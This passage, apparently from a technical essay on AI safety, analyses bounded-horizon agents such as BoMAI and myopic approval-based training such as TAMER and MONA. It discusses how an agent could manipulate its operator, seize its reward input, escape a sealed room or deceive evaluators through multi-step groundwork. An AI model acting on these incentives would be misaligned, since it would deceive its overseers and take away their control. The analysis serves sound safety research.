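Like other bounds on the horizon, episodes leave the agent's memory intact. As Cohen points out in the Hear This Idea interview, the agent doesn't have to relearn in each episode where it is or who it is talking to. BoMAI's world-models can also use unlimited memory between episodes to track changes outside. BoMAI can therefore infer that a laboratory has probably finished a test since the operator's last visit, even though it had no stake in the result when it proposed the test.

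Within an episode, BoMAI makes the best plan that its model allows. It can spend 20 of its 100 steps asking questions if the answers help it earn more in the other 80.

### A research programme made of episodes

People can recover much of what the agent loses to the bound by running episodes in sequence. Cohen's example on the forum is a cancer researcher who asks BoMAI for a research proposal, tests it outside and returns with the results. The researcher learns something even if the test fails.

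Suppose three mechanisms could explain a tumour's growth, and BoMAI has one world-model for each, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. In the first episode, which takes an afternoon, BoMAI recommends a compound that should work if the first mechanism is right. The researcher questions BoMAI, rewards each answer for how plausible it seems, and then leaves. A laboratory spends six months testing the compound, which fails.

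The researcher goes back in and types up the results. If the probability of failure was 20 percent under the first mechanism and 80 percent under the other two, the three mechanisms now have probabilities of 20, 48 and 32 percent. BoMAI chooses its world-model only at the start of an episode, so the researcher ends this one early and begins another. BoMAI now plans with the second mechanism and recommends a different compound. If it had started with a single model that treated the mechanism as uncertain, it could have adapted as soon as it read the results.

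After ten rounds of testing, the programme has lasted five years. The researchers chose the goal, paid for the tests and decided each time whether to return, so they did all the long-run planning. BoMAI gave expert advice over a series of afternoons and never planned past the end of an episode.

BoMAI has no reason of its own to prepare for the next round. In the first episode, it might choose between recommending a dull experiment that would distinguish the three mechanisms and an exciting one that would settle little. If the researcher gives a reward of 0.8 per step for discussing the dull experiment and 0.9 for the exciting one, BoMAI recommends the exciting one, even if it can predict the wasted six months. The researcher could correct this by rewarding proposals for their expected long-run usefulness, but would then have to judge that usefulness in advance. An advantage of this indifference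 is that BoMAI also has no reason to save its best idea for a later episode or to make the researcher dependent on its advice.

Repeated episodes can also help operators catch bad advice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that, after a proposal turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team should ask for a new one and, in the next episode, ask for the best argument against it. Wei Dai objected that the team would have to search an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments by hand. If every claim has three plausible counterarguments and the dispute goes five levels deep, a complete search takes 363 further episodes.

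Cohen agreed that the number grows exponentially, but expected operators to get better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, which would eventually make sound reasoning the easiest way to convince them. Wei Dai thought operators might face an endless supply of arguments that exploit human weaknesses. Neither had evidence to settle this, and the answer probably depends on the field, since operators who can test a compound can check BoMAI much more reliably than those who can only compare arguments.

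An earlier idea of Cohen's would let outside results determine the reward. After receiving BoMAI's answer, the operator must make a prediction about a randomly chosen question before leaving. Once the outcome is known, the prediction's accuracy determines BoMAI's reward. BoMAI would then gain from giving the operator true and useful information, even if the operator could not recognize it as such.

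For this to be safe, BoMAI's models must treat the outcome as independent of its answer, or BoMAI would have a reason to influence the outcome. Cohen had little confidence in the details, and also noted that an agent asked how to cure cancer might teach the operator some economics instead, if that would improve the predictions more.

### Objections about usefulness

Much of the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* concerned whether BoMAI would be worth using. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why anyone with a world model good enough for BoMAI would not use that model instead to simulate a person thinking for a very long time. Christiano expected this to be safer and more useful. Cohen replied that BoMAI would achieve more per unit of computation, since it could surpass people while its models of them were still rough.

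Christiano then pointed out how much computation BoMAI's search requires. With only two possible actions per step, BoMAI must evaluate 2^m action sequences for an episode of length m, which is about 10^30 for m = 100. Christiano bet that a group of 2^m people would do better, because they could carry out the same search and would probably find something smarter to do. Cohen admitted to having no practical algorithm for general intelligence, but expected a practical version to replace the exhaustive search with a sampling method such as Monte Carlo tree search. Cohen saw no low limit on how competitive the approach could become, since BoMAI is basically an ordinary reinforcement learner with an unusual prior.

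The amount of computation needed for search is a serious objection to BoMAI as a practical design, but it has little to do with the bounded horizon. AIXI has the same problem, and a longer horizon makes it worse. Christiano's more general point is harder to dismiss. If an agent becomes safe only in a limit where it is also hopelessly inefficient, we can infer little from that limit about agents that people might build.

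Christiano thought the main problem with BoMAI was that it gives "answers that look good to a human" rather than good answers. Someone relying on it in a complicated world would quickly fall behind competitors with less restricted AI advisers. This objection does apply to the episodes themselves, because they end before the results of the advice are known. Cohen replied that mistakes inside the room are not catastrophic, so people can keep adjusting the setup until convincing answers are also good ones. Wei Dai had raised the same problem, and Cohen reported that the two of them had not reached agreement on it.

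Another commenter argued that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, because manipulation would be the easier way to get a perfect reward. Cohen expected manipulation to be hard compared with most tasks, but proposed a safeguard in case it turned out to be easy: a second person who watches the operator and can set the episode's rewards to zero. The commenter replied that protecting the operator better would make BoMAI more likely to look for a way out of the room. Cohen disagreed, because power outside the room is worthless to BoMAI as long as the room is secure.

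Wei Dai thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that manipulation would be BoMAI's best strategy, given enough exchanges and long enough answers. Limiting both would reduce the danger by giving BoMAI less time to win over the operator, but it would also leave less room for ambitious, useful planning.

Another critic feared that the system would be neither safe nor useful. If it recommended wind farms that later killed birds and let pests multiply, the episode would already be over, so BoMAI could neither correct its advice nor lose reward for it. Repeated episodes partly answer this objection, since operators can report the damage and ask for a remedy, but BoMAI would still have had no incentive to avoid the damage. The critic also expected owners to remove the restrictions and run the system continuously to keep up with rivals. Cohen replied that this pressure exists with or without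 BoMAI, and that operators who believed the restrictions prevented human extinction would keep them.

### How short an episode has to be

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that advanced agents would have an incentive to take control of their own reward. They discuss five approaches to avoiding this and have concerns about all of them. One is myopia, their term for a short horizon, and the others are imitation learning, quantilization, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning.

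In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen explains how myopia weakens the paper's argument, which assumes that the agent gives up little by experimenting compared with what it might gain. A five-step experiment takes up 0.0005 percent of a million-step horizon but 10 percent of a 50-step one, so a myopic agent has much less reason to test whether it can interfere with its reward. This reluctance to explore is useful here, though it also makes a short-sighted agent settle for the worse arm of a bandit.

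Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to gain reward in the next hour, but is nervous about testing how far designers can extend the horizon. An agent may also be able to disable the clock that ends its episode. This could take far less time than taking over the world, so designers would have to consider how long it would take. BoMAI is less vulnerable because its value formula never includes more than m rewards, so a broken clock could at most keep a time limit from ending the episode early.

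Cohen also accepts that the sealed room limits how useful the agent can be. The agent cannot improve the world directly, so it can help only through what the person inside comes to understand.

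## Human estimates of long-run value as the reward for each step

A researcher working with BoMAI could reward a proposal for its likely usefulness years later. The main workaround for a bounded horizon applies the same idea to every action. The agent's reward for each action is a person's estimate of how good that action is in the long run. An agent with a one-step horizon can then take on projects whose benefits come much later, because the estimate already includes those benefits.

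In the setup example, a one-step agent never builds the machine, because each step of ordinary work gives a reward of 1/2 and each step of building gives 0. If a person rates building above ordinary work at every stage, the agent builds the machine, however long the setup takes.

### How the proposal developed

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, proposed an early version. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. A program learns from these key presses to predict how the trainer would rate each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating, without considering the ratings that later actions might receive. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, justify this by noting that an attentive trainer can consider an action's long-term effects before rating it. The trainer then takes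 over credit assignment, the work of tracing an eventual success or failure back to the actions that caused it.

Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines in their third game. An earlier learning program had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. The trainers' reaction time was a problem in faster tasks such as Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

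In 2014 Christiano extended the idea to agents of any ability. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer does not have to rate every action, because the agent can usually predict the rating.

Since those predictions are uncertain, the ratings have to reflect how much better one action is than another. In Christiano's example, an agent can drive across a bridge or take a detour. It thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected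 rating of 0.99, so the agent takes the detour.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues preferred to have people judge outcomes. A learned model turns these judgments into rewards, and a reinforcement learning agent works out which actions lead to good outcomes. They objected that rating individual actions by their value leaves credit assignment to the user, who must then know roughly how to do the task well. In their view, this approach typically doesn't produce strongly superhuman performance.

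In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) returned to one-step training as a safety measure. Their agent maximizes the sum of an immediate reward and an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

### Why perfect estimates are enough

Let Q*(h, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a after history h and behaves optimally from then on. It is convenient here not to divide by the remaining discount weight, so with γ = 0.99 values range from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1. If h′ is the history one step later, then

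Q*(h, a) = E[r + γ V*(h′)] and V*(h) = max_a Q*(h, a)

An agent that receives Q*(h, a) as its reward and looks one step ahead picks an action that maximises Q*(h, a), so it never loses achievable value through a bad choice. Since this holds at every step, it behaves optimally over the whole future, although it never considers anything beyond the next rating.

This calculation uses the evaluator's discount function. A designer can keep the agent's horizon at one step while the evaluator uses γ = 0.9999 or the growing-horizon weights 1/(k(k+1)). If the estimates are perfect, the agent then recovers everything it lost to the short horizon, including projects with a long setup and the average reward they bring.

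Human estimates of long-run value also restore exploration. In the bandit example, an agent with γ = 0.99 gives up on arm B after three failures. An evaluator with the same beliefs but γ = 0.999 still rates a fourth pull of B above the safe arm. An evaluator who knows whether B is good can do better still, because their estimates also pass that knowledge to the agent.

The correct ratings can be very close. With γ = 0.999, values range from 0 to 1,000. At the start of the 100-step project, building now is worth 904.8. Doing one step of ordinary work first and then building is worth 904.4, because Q* is calculated as if the agent chooses correctly from the next step on. The evaluator has to notice a difference of 0.4 on a scale of 1,000, even though never building would lose about 405.

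An evaluator can avoid giving such large, similar numbers by rating each action's advantage, Q*(h, a) − V*(h). The best action then gets 0 and every worse action gets a negative number, here −0.4. The agent chooses the same action either way, because V*(h) is the same for every action. But the evaluator still has to know which action is better.

### Whose later behaviour the estimate assumes

Few people can judge what would follow an action if every later choice were optimal. They can more easily imagine taking over after the action and continuing in their own way. If π is the person's policy, they are estimating Q^π(h, a), the value of taking action a after history h and following π from then on.

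An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q^π does at least as well as the person, and often better. Suppose the person finishes any machine that needs at most 40 more steps and otherwise does ordinary work. With γ = 0.999 and 41 steps remaining, the person would finish the machine after one more step of building. Building is therefore worth about 960, against 500 for ordinary work, so the agent builds. With 42 steps remaining, the person would abandon the machine after one more step. Building is then worth only 499.5, so the agent does ordinary work, even though finishing the machine would be worth about 959.

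In this example, the agent looks one step further ahead than the person. If the person studies the agent's behaviour and bases new ratings on it, the agent's limit rises from 41 steps to 42. After 60 rounds in total, the agent accepts the 100-step project. This procedure is called policy iteration, and in a finite MDP it eventually reaches the optimal policy if each round of ratings is exact.

A single round can help a lot when there are many small mistakes to correct. The backgammon program TD-Gammon plays much better when it rates each move by simulating many games in which a fixed policy makes all the later moves.

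An evaluator who assumes optimal later behaviour can even do harm if later ratings are unreliable. Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 if the agent takes 20 correct steps in a row and 0 otherwise, while a safe route is worth 0.8. An evaluator who assumes perfect execution recommends the shortcut. But if each later rating has a 95 percent chance of being right, the agent completes the shortcut only about 36 percent of the time, so an evaluator who allows for mistakes recommends the safe route.

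### What errors in the estimates cost

Suppose people estimate the value of situations instead of individual actions, and their estimate V̂(h) is never off by more than ε. The agent considers each plan for the next H steps and gives it the score

E[r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^(H−1) r_{t+H−1} + γ^H V̂(h_{t+H})]

It then takes the first step of the best plan and plans again. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, a textbook, makes this combination of a limited horizon and an estimate of what follows its main subject, and has a section on performance bounds for it. The standard bound on the agent's loss compared with optimal behaviour is

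2γ^H ε / (1 − γ)

The bound holds because the error in V̂ changes a plan's score by at most γ^H ε. The agent can overrate its chosen plan by that much and underrate the best plan by the same amount, so its next action loses at most 2γ^H ε in long-run value. It can lose this much at every step, and the bound is the discounted sum of these losses. If people rate actions directly, with errors of at most ε, the same argument gives a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ).

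The table shows the bound for γ = 0.99, where the maximum value is 100.

| Largest error ε | One step | 50 steps | 459 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | No guarantee | No guarantee | 1.98 |

With one-step lookahead, an agent can therefore lose about 2 percent of the maximum value from an error of one part in 10,000. An error of 1 percent of the scale makes the bound useless, because the bound then exceeds the maximum value. Looking 50 steps ahead helps only modestly. To make up for errors of that size, the agent has to look nearly as far ahead as it would without human estimates.

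Losses close to the bound are possible because the same small error can mislead the agent at every step. Suppose the agent is in a room that gives a reward of 0.481 per step and can move permanently to a room that gives 0.5, starting with the step on which it moves. Both rooms have a true value of 50, since the agent can always move at once. If people overrate the first room at 50.01 and underrate the second at 49.99, staying scores 49.9909 and moving scores 49.9901. The agent stays, and because it faces the same choice at every later step, it never moves. It ends up with 48.1 instead of 50, a loss of 1.9. An agent that looks two steps ahead would move, because the reward it gives up by staying twice exceeds the difference in the estimates.

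The bound describes the worst case, and typical losses can be much smaller. An error that affects all options equally causes no loss. In linear control problems with quadratic costs, a standard test case, halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

The proof doesn't require a finite set of states, so the bound also holds when values depend on whole histories, as they do for a universal agent. But the bound's condition becomes much harder to meet. The 100-step project has 101 states, and a person could rate each one once. With two possible actions and two possible percepts per step, there are about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps, and the agent never encounters the same one twice, so people have to judge each new history by its resemblance to others. They may also miss something that the agent observed a million steps ago and still remembers.

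In a finite MDP, there is a smallest difference in value between an optimal action and a suboptimal one. Once the lookahead H is long enough that 2γ^H ε is below that difference, the agent's choices are exactly optimal. This guarantee is also lost when there are infinitely many histories, because the differences can be arbitrarily small. A longer lookahead still reduces the loss but may never eliminate it.

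### Giving estimates to an agent that looks several steps ahead

If a designer wants an agent with a ten-step window to use human estimates too, the way the agent receives them matters a great deal. Suppose an errand earns a single reward of 1 on completion, and the agent is one step from finishing but can wait indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, a perfect evaluator rates finishing at 1 and waiting at 0.99, because the agent can still finish at the next step. A one-step agent takes the action with the higher rating, so it finishes the errand.

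An agent that adds up its ratings over ten steps gets a higher total by waiting for nine steps, at about 0.99 each, and then finishing for 1. Each rating for waiting already includes the future reward for completing the errand, so the agent counts that reward repeatedly. If its ten-step window moves forward with it, the agent makes the same plan at every step and never finishes.

A second method is to pay only for changes in the estimate, in addition to the ordinary reward:

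r + γ V̂(h′) − V̂(h)

This is called potential-based shaping, and it uses the same formula as the progress scores that did not change the decision about the 69-step project. The intermediate estimates cancel here too, but if the agent stops counting after m steps, two estimates remain: the starting one, which the agent can no longer change, and the final one, γ^m V̂(h_{t+m}). The agent therefore ranks its plans exactly as in the error bound, with H = m.

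The designer can also give ordinary rewards during the window and a single estimate of long-run value at its end, as in chess programs. The two methods lead to the same choices, as the table shows for the errand. All rewards and estimates in the table are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step.

| What the agent receives | Finish now | Wait nine steps, then finish |
|---|---|---|
| A value estimate at every step, added up | 1 | 9.48 |
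| Reward plus changes in the estimate | 0 | −0.09 |
| Reward plus one estimate at the end | 1 | 0.91 |

Rewarding the agent for changes in estimated value gives it feedback at every step, which can speed up learning, but people have to estimate the value of every intermediate situation. A single reward at the end takes much less human effort, but the agent has to work out which of its steps helped. It also requires a fixed end, such as the end of an episode. With a moving window, the end never arrives, so the agent has to predict what the estimate would be.

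For an agent that discounts all future steps with the same γ, the final estimate has no weight, so shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. For a one-step agent, the final estimate is one step away and supplies all of the agent's foresight. The agent's discount factor also has to match the one used in the shaping rewards. If the agent counts all ten steps equally while the shaping rewards use γ = 0.99, it loses 1 percent of the estimate at each intermediate step, which gives it a reason to avoid promising situations until the end of its window.

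### What happened when agents added up human ratings

People's ratings caused a similar problem in experiments. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier projects had discounted human reward unusually steeply, and tested longer horizons. They already knew that trainers tend to give more reward than punishment overall, as 45 of the 46 people who trained agents in two earlier studies had done.

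In their first experiment, Knox and Stone used 19 models of how individual trainers had rated actions in Mountain Car. Agents maximized the predicted ratings with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit. With γ = 0.99, 18 models led to that result. The agents had still learned, since they collected more predicted approval with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. The five agents that the researchers watched kept going around in circles.

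If going in a circle earns an average rating of 0.5 per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 values circling indefinitely at about 50. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the ratings, so the agent avoids the goal unless the trainer gives a very large reward for reaching it. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

The trainers in that experiment had originally taught one-step agents and might have rated a far-sighted agent differently. A second experiment therefore let people train agents with five different discount factors. The agents had to reach the goal in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Performance again got worse as γ increased. Most trainers whose agents had a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, but many still couldn't get their agents to the goal. Of the 42 models of trainers' ratings, 35 contained a circuit with positive total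 reward.

Perfect advantage ratings would not cause this problem because they are never positive, so no circuit can earn more than the optimal route. Making all human ratings negative would have a similar effect, but Knox and Stone rejected this because the agent would then want to reach any ending, good or bad. Instead, they sent the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal and let the ratings continue, so reaching the goal no longer cut off approval. Agents with γ = 0.99 then succeeded about as often as agents with shorter horizons.

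Some of the far-sighted agents also learned where the goal was, whereas the short-sighted ones mostly learned which moves their trainers liked. Knox and Stone took the agents that had learned to reach the goal reliably and blocked the usual route. With γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way, while none with γ below 0.9 did. A one-step agent can also adapt to a blocked route, but only if somebody rates the new moves.

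### The evaluator's foresight as a ceiling

A one-step agent pursues a long-run strategy only if the evaluator can see that each step of the strategy is worthwhile. In the Tetris experiment, most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Programs that searched directly for high-scoring policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games to do so. The trainers' judgment may not fully explain why their agents scored lower, since the agents also used a very simple model to predict ratings.

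Ordinary reinforcement learning can find strategies that experts don't understand. The Go program AlphaGo did this with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder and understood to be brilliant only after the game. If those players had rated each possible move in advance, a one-step agent trained on their ratings would not have played it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss because a strategy that experts can't understand may also be harmful. They don't recommend their method for the AI systems of 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

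In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or they can reject it. If they reject every proposal they don't understand, they permanently give up a large part of what the AI could do.

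The agent's own knowledge doesn't overcome this limit. Suppose the agent thinks a new design has a 90 percent chance of working, while the evaluator thinks it has a 10 percent chance. A working design is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and a conventional design is worth 0.4. The evaluator honestly rates the new design at 0.1 and the conventional one at 0.4. The agent uses its own beliefs only to predict these ratings, so it builds the conventional design, even though by those beliefs it gives up 0.5 in expected value.

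The agent can still achieve more than the evaluator could alone. People can often recognize a good idea that they would never have had, and an agent can search millions of possibilities for one that they would rate highly. It can also act much faster than a person and at any hour. The agent may explain its proposal before the evaluator rates it, which would help in the example above if the explanation is sound. Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations also make it easier for the agent to earn a high rating for a bad action.

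Rating an action before its consequences are known is usually harder than judging the result. An ordinary far-sighted agent that emails a client can receive its reward when the reply arrives, but a one-step agent needs a rating for the email itself. Evaluators can put far more effort into that rating than the agent put into the action, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets, tournaments or even research projects. But they rule out ratings based on what the action led to, because such ratings could bring back the incentives that the short horizon was meant to remove.

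### Raising the ceiling with AI assistance

The usual reply is that the human evaluator can have help. Leike and colleagues propose a recursive scheme in which people train AI assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to judge harder tasks. For a drug proposal, one assistant might check the statistics, another might look for side effects and a third might estimate the cost of manufacturing. The person combines their findings into a rating. The agent that learns from these ratings can then help evaluate the next agent. Leike and colleagues proposed this for judging outcomes, but the same kind of help could improve estimates of an action's long-run value.

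In Christiano's version, called amplification, many copies of the current agent help a person rate its actions. The group is too slow and expensive to make every decision, but it should be more capable than any single copy. The agent learns to predict the group's ratings, and copies of the improved agent then make the next group more capable. At each stage, the group needs to be only slightly more capable than the agent. This resembles the repeated rounds of rating in the setup example, which extended the agent's foresight from 41 steps to 100.

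In debate, another AI argues against the proposed action and a person judges the exchange. This could help the judge appreciate an unfamiliar design if they can follow the decisive arguments. Wei Dai's doubts about using BoMAI to criticize its own proposals also apply here, because people may find some bad arguments more convincing than good ones.

All these methods depend on the errors staying small as the evaluators improve. If an assistant overlooks a side effect, the rating will be wrong too, and the next generation of assistants may learn from it. With γ = 0.99 and one-step lookahead, the error bound guarantees nothing once the errors reach only about half a percent of the scale. Farquhar and colleagues expect that better oversight may still not cover every strategy that reinforcement learning can find.

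AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions from the results of games against itself. Human foresight therefore did not limit its estimates of long-run value, which became far better than human ones. An evaluator cannot learn this way under the rule that ratings must not depend on the results of the agent's own actions. People can still learn from results that the agent did not influence, such as how earlier drugs performed. Their estimates should therefore be most reliable in fields with many similar past cases and least reliable for projects unlike anything tried before.

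## Whether human value estimates bring long-horizon incentives back

Perfect estimates of long-run value would make a one-step agent seek resources and influence again, because an action's value includes the rewards they later bring. An agent with γ = 0.99 never spends 200 days gaining influence to raise its daily reward from 1/2 to 1. But suppose a one-step agent gets its ratings from a perfect forecaster who uses γ = 0.9999. On a scale from 0 to 10,000, starting today is worth 9,802.0, starting after one more day of ordinary work is worth 9,801.5, and never starting is worth 5,000. The agent therefore starts today, and continuing is rated highest on each of the next 199 days.

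Whether long-horizon incentives return also depends on what the forecaster is estimating. Suppose the agent could spend ten days preparing to take over the keyboard on which people enter its reward. It would then record a reward of 1 every day, whereas honest work earns 0.9. A person forecasting recorded reward would value the takeover at 9,990 and honest work at 9,000. A person judging how much the takeover would benefit the people involved would rate it near zero, since they would lose control of the agent and get no work from it.

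A perfect forecast of recorded reward restores every incentive that the bound removed, while a perfect estimate of what people want restores only those they would welcome, such as the incentive to raise money for a hospital. Real evaluators make mistakes, and the dispute is about which incentives those mistakes restore.

### Whether approval is reward in another form

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Arguments against myopic training* that approval based on expected outcomes leads to the same behaviour as ordinary reward. Ngo's example is an agent that earns points for collecting berries. If it is far-sighted, it has reason to acquire tools, land and power, which help it collect more. If a supervisor instead approves of each action according to how many berries it will probably lead to, and forecasts well, the agent again learns to acquire tools, land and power.

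Ngo supported this with a formula. Let M(h, a) be the rating for action a after history h, and let h′ be the history one step later. A far-sighted agent makes the same choices as the one-step agent if its reward is

R = M(h, a) − γ · max_{a′} M(h′, a′)

The formula is the definition of Q* rearranged. In the errand example, a perfect evaluator with γ = 0.99 rates finishing at 1 and waiting at 0.99. Finishing ends the errand, so its reward is 1. Waiting gets 0.99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0, so the formula recovers the original rewards.

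Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, accepted the formula but saw little use in it, because the agent can already see from the ratings which actions are good, and converting them into rewards forces it to work this out again. Another reply pointed out that the formula applies to any ratings, even random ones. An agent that follows random ratings also maximizes some reward function, but nobody would expect it to gather power. The equivalence therefore can't show that approval is dangerous without facts about how people arrive at their ratings.

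Shah's main argument was that a small mistake in a reward function can make a catastrophe the best plan, because a far-sighted agent looks for whatever plan earns the most. A small mistake in approval rarely does so, because the plan's individual steps look bad to the person rating them. If the berry collector began taking over the world, the supervisor would disapprove and the agent would stop. Shah also cited an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect points and never finished the race. A person rating each turn of the wheel would not have approved of the circling. Knox and Stone's experiments fit this argument, since the agents that went in circles there were the far-sighted ones that added up their trainers' ratings.

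Ngo replied that a supervisor who gives rewards can also penalize a takeover, if they notice it. Shah agreed that a person giving rewards would probably have stopped the boat too, but thought that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. Ngo thought this was true only of tasks where people already know what the agent should do, which excludes superhuman Go. To supervise an agent that finds new strategies, people would have to predict and judge the outcome of each action, and they would make the same mistakes as they would in a reward function.

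Shah did not think that people usually judge actions this way. Most people reject killing one person to supply organs for five others, and they do so without first forecasting the consequences. Shah also expected AI assistance to make the evaluator more capable than the agent. By the end, both thought they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences, and Ngo thought the answer would depend on how AI-assisted evaluation works in practice.

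For a universal agent, Shah's second assumption is hard to defend, because no team of people and assistants that could be built can match an agent that considers every computable environment. The point about rules is easier to defend. An evaluator who gives zero to any attempt to take over the keyboard, regardless of its predicted consequences, removes the incentive for attempts they recognize. This rule makes the ratings safer by making them less accurate forecasts of recorded reward.

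Ngo also acknowledged that the equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with its ratings. If it can raise the feedback it gets at certain later steps, a far-sighted agent has a reason to reach those steps that a one-step agent lacks. Ngo thought this mattered little in practice, since a system in training is very unlikely to find a way to alter its training code by chance. But a universal agent doesn't rely on chance, because it considers every plan within its horizon, so for this kind of agent the exception matters more than the equivalence.

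### Whether separate mistakes add up to a dangerous plan

Alex Turner, who joined the discussion, compared two ways of getting an AI to give Turner a fun day. An agent that maximizes an imperfect measure of Turner's fun might take over the world to increase that measure, and Turner would not enjoy the day. An agent that maximizes Turner's approval of each action would need Turner to approve of every step towards the takeover. Many separately predicted judgements would have to combine into a dangerous policy. Turner thought this was possible but was not convinced it would happen.

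Ngo objected that the judgements are not really separate, because the supervisor applies the same standard to each of them. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps and the supervisor has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving each one. If the mistakes are independent, the whole plan has a 1 in 10^20 chance of getting through. If they all result from one false belief, which the supervisor has a 10 percent chance of holding, the plan has a 10 percent chance of getting through.

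Abram Demski, another participant, made a similar distinction for an imagined hierarchy of people who answer questions by passing parts of them to others. Random errors in individual answers would do little harm, but a wrong conclusion about human values would be much worse because it would affect every answer that relied on it.

Turner's argument also depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. Suppose one available action in a million gets a high rating it doesn't deserve. An agent that considers 1,000 actions has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding such an action, while one that considers ten million almost certainly finds one. A universal agent considers them all. If its actions are long messages, it will find the most persuasive one, as Wei Dai feared of BoMAI. Small errors in approval are therefore a greater concern for a universal agent than for the learning systems Shah had in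 mind.

Even so, a mistake about a single action is different from a long-horizon incentive. A one-step agent sends the persuasive message to get a high rating for that message. It has no reason to act now to make later messages more persuasive.

### Ratings given before and after the outcome

An example shows when that restraint disappears. An agent works for two steps and receives a rating after each. Honest work earns 0.6 both times. The agent can instead use the first step to prepare to mislead the evaluator, for example by choosing which measurements the evaluator will later see. This preparation looks slightly unhelpful and earns 0.4, but the second step then earns an undeserved 1.0.

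| | Honest work | Groundwork | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step agent, total of both ratings | 1.2 | 1.4 | Groundwork |
| One-step agent, rated at once | 0.6 | 0.4 | Honest work |
| One-step agent, rated after the outcome | 0.6 | 0.9 | Groundwork |

The one-step agent chooses honest work as long as the evaluator finds the groundwork less useful than honest work at the time. This holds even if the agent can predict the undeserved 1.0 perfectly and the evaluator would never detect the deception.

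In the last row, the evaluator waits until the second step is over before rating the first. The result looks excellent, so the evaluator concludes that the first step was a good idea after all and rates it 0.9. The agent still maximizes a single rating, but that rating now includes the benefit of the deception. A rating that depends only partly on the outcome can be enough to make the agent choose the groundwork. If the final rating is a weighted average of the evaluator's first and later impressions, the agent does so once the later impression has a weight above 40 percent.

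Shah had suggested that a human supervisor could watch a whole sequence of actions and then approve or disapprove of each. Ngo called this semi-myopia and noted that it would make evaluation much easier. But if several actions together mislead the supervisor about the result, the supervisor will approve of all of them. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a given number of steps should rate the actions before that many steps have passed. Shah was later the senior author of *MONA*, which rules out ratings based on observed consequences and thanks Ngo for conversations about the failures of myopia.

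Waiting is also risky because the agent may have changed the person who gives the rating. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine an AI that can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates this outcome at −100 beforehand and 100 afterwards. If the later Bob rates the AI, manipulating him is the best choice even with a horizon of one step.

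Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to arrive at a rating, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the groundwork, assuming that honest work is always rated 0.6.

| Basis for the rating | Rating of the groundwork |
|---|---|
| The evaluator imagines finishing the task personally | 0.4 or less |
| The evaluator predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | 0.4 |
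| A more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | 0.4 to 0.9, depending on what it forecasts |
| The evaluator finishes the task, perhaps in a simulation, and uses the resulting score | Up to 0.9 if the groundwork also misleads the evaluator there |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | 0.9 if the simulation reproduces the evaluator's mistake |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | 0.9 |

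The first method is very restrictive because it gives no credit for anything the evaluator could not have completed alone. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be right in many cases, since people can often see why a step is useful without being able to carry out the rest of the plan. The last method gives the agent the same incentives as ordinary far-sighted training. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to explore how far down the list a designer can safely go, but the question is still open.

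### Forecasts that already contain the deception

Even if the evaluator fixes its rating before the outcome, it can still reward deception when the forecast it relies on already accounts for that deception. Suppose the evaluator asks a prediction market what score the agent's work will eventually receive. Some traders notice that the agent's groundwork will mislead the evaluator, so they correctly bet on a high score, but they have no financial incentive to explain why. The evaluator sees the high forecast and rates the groundwork 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues warn of this case, in which the evaluator rewards a trick without understanding it.

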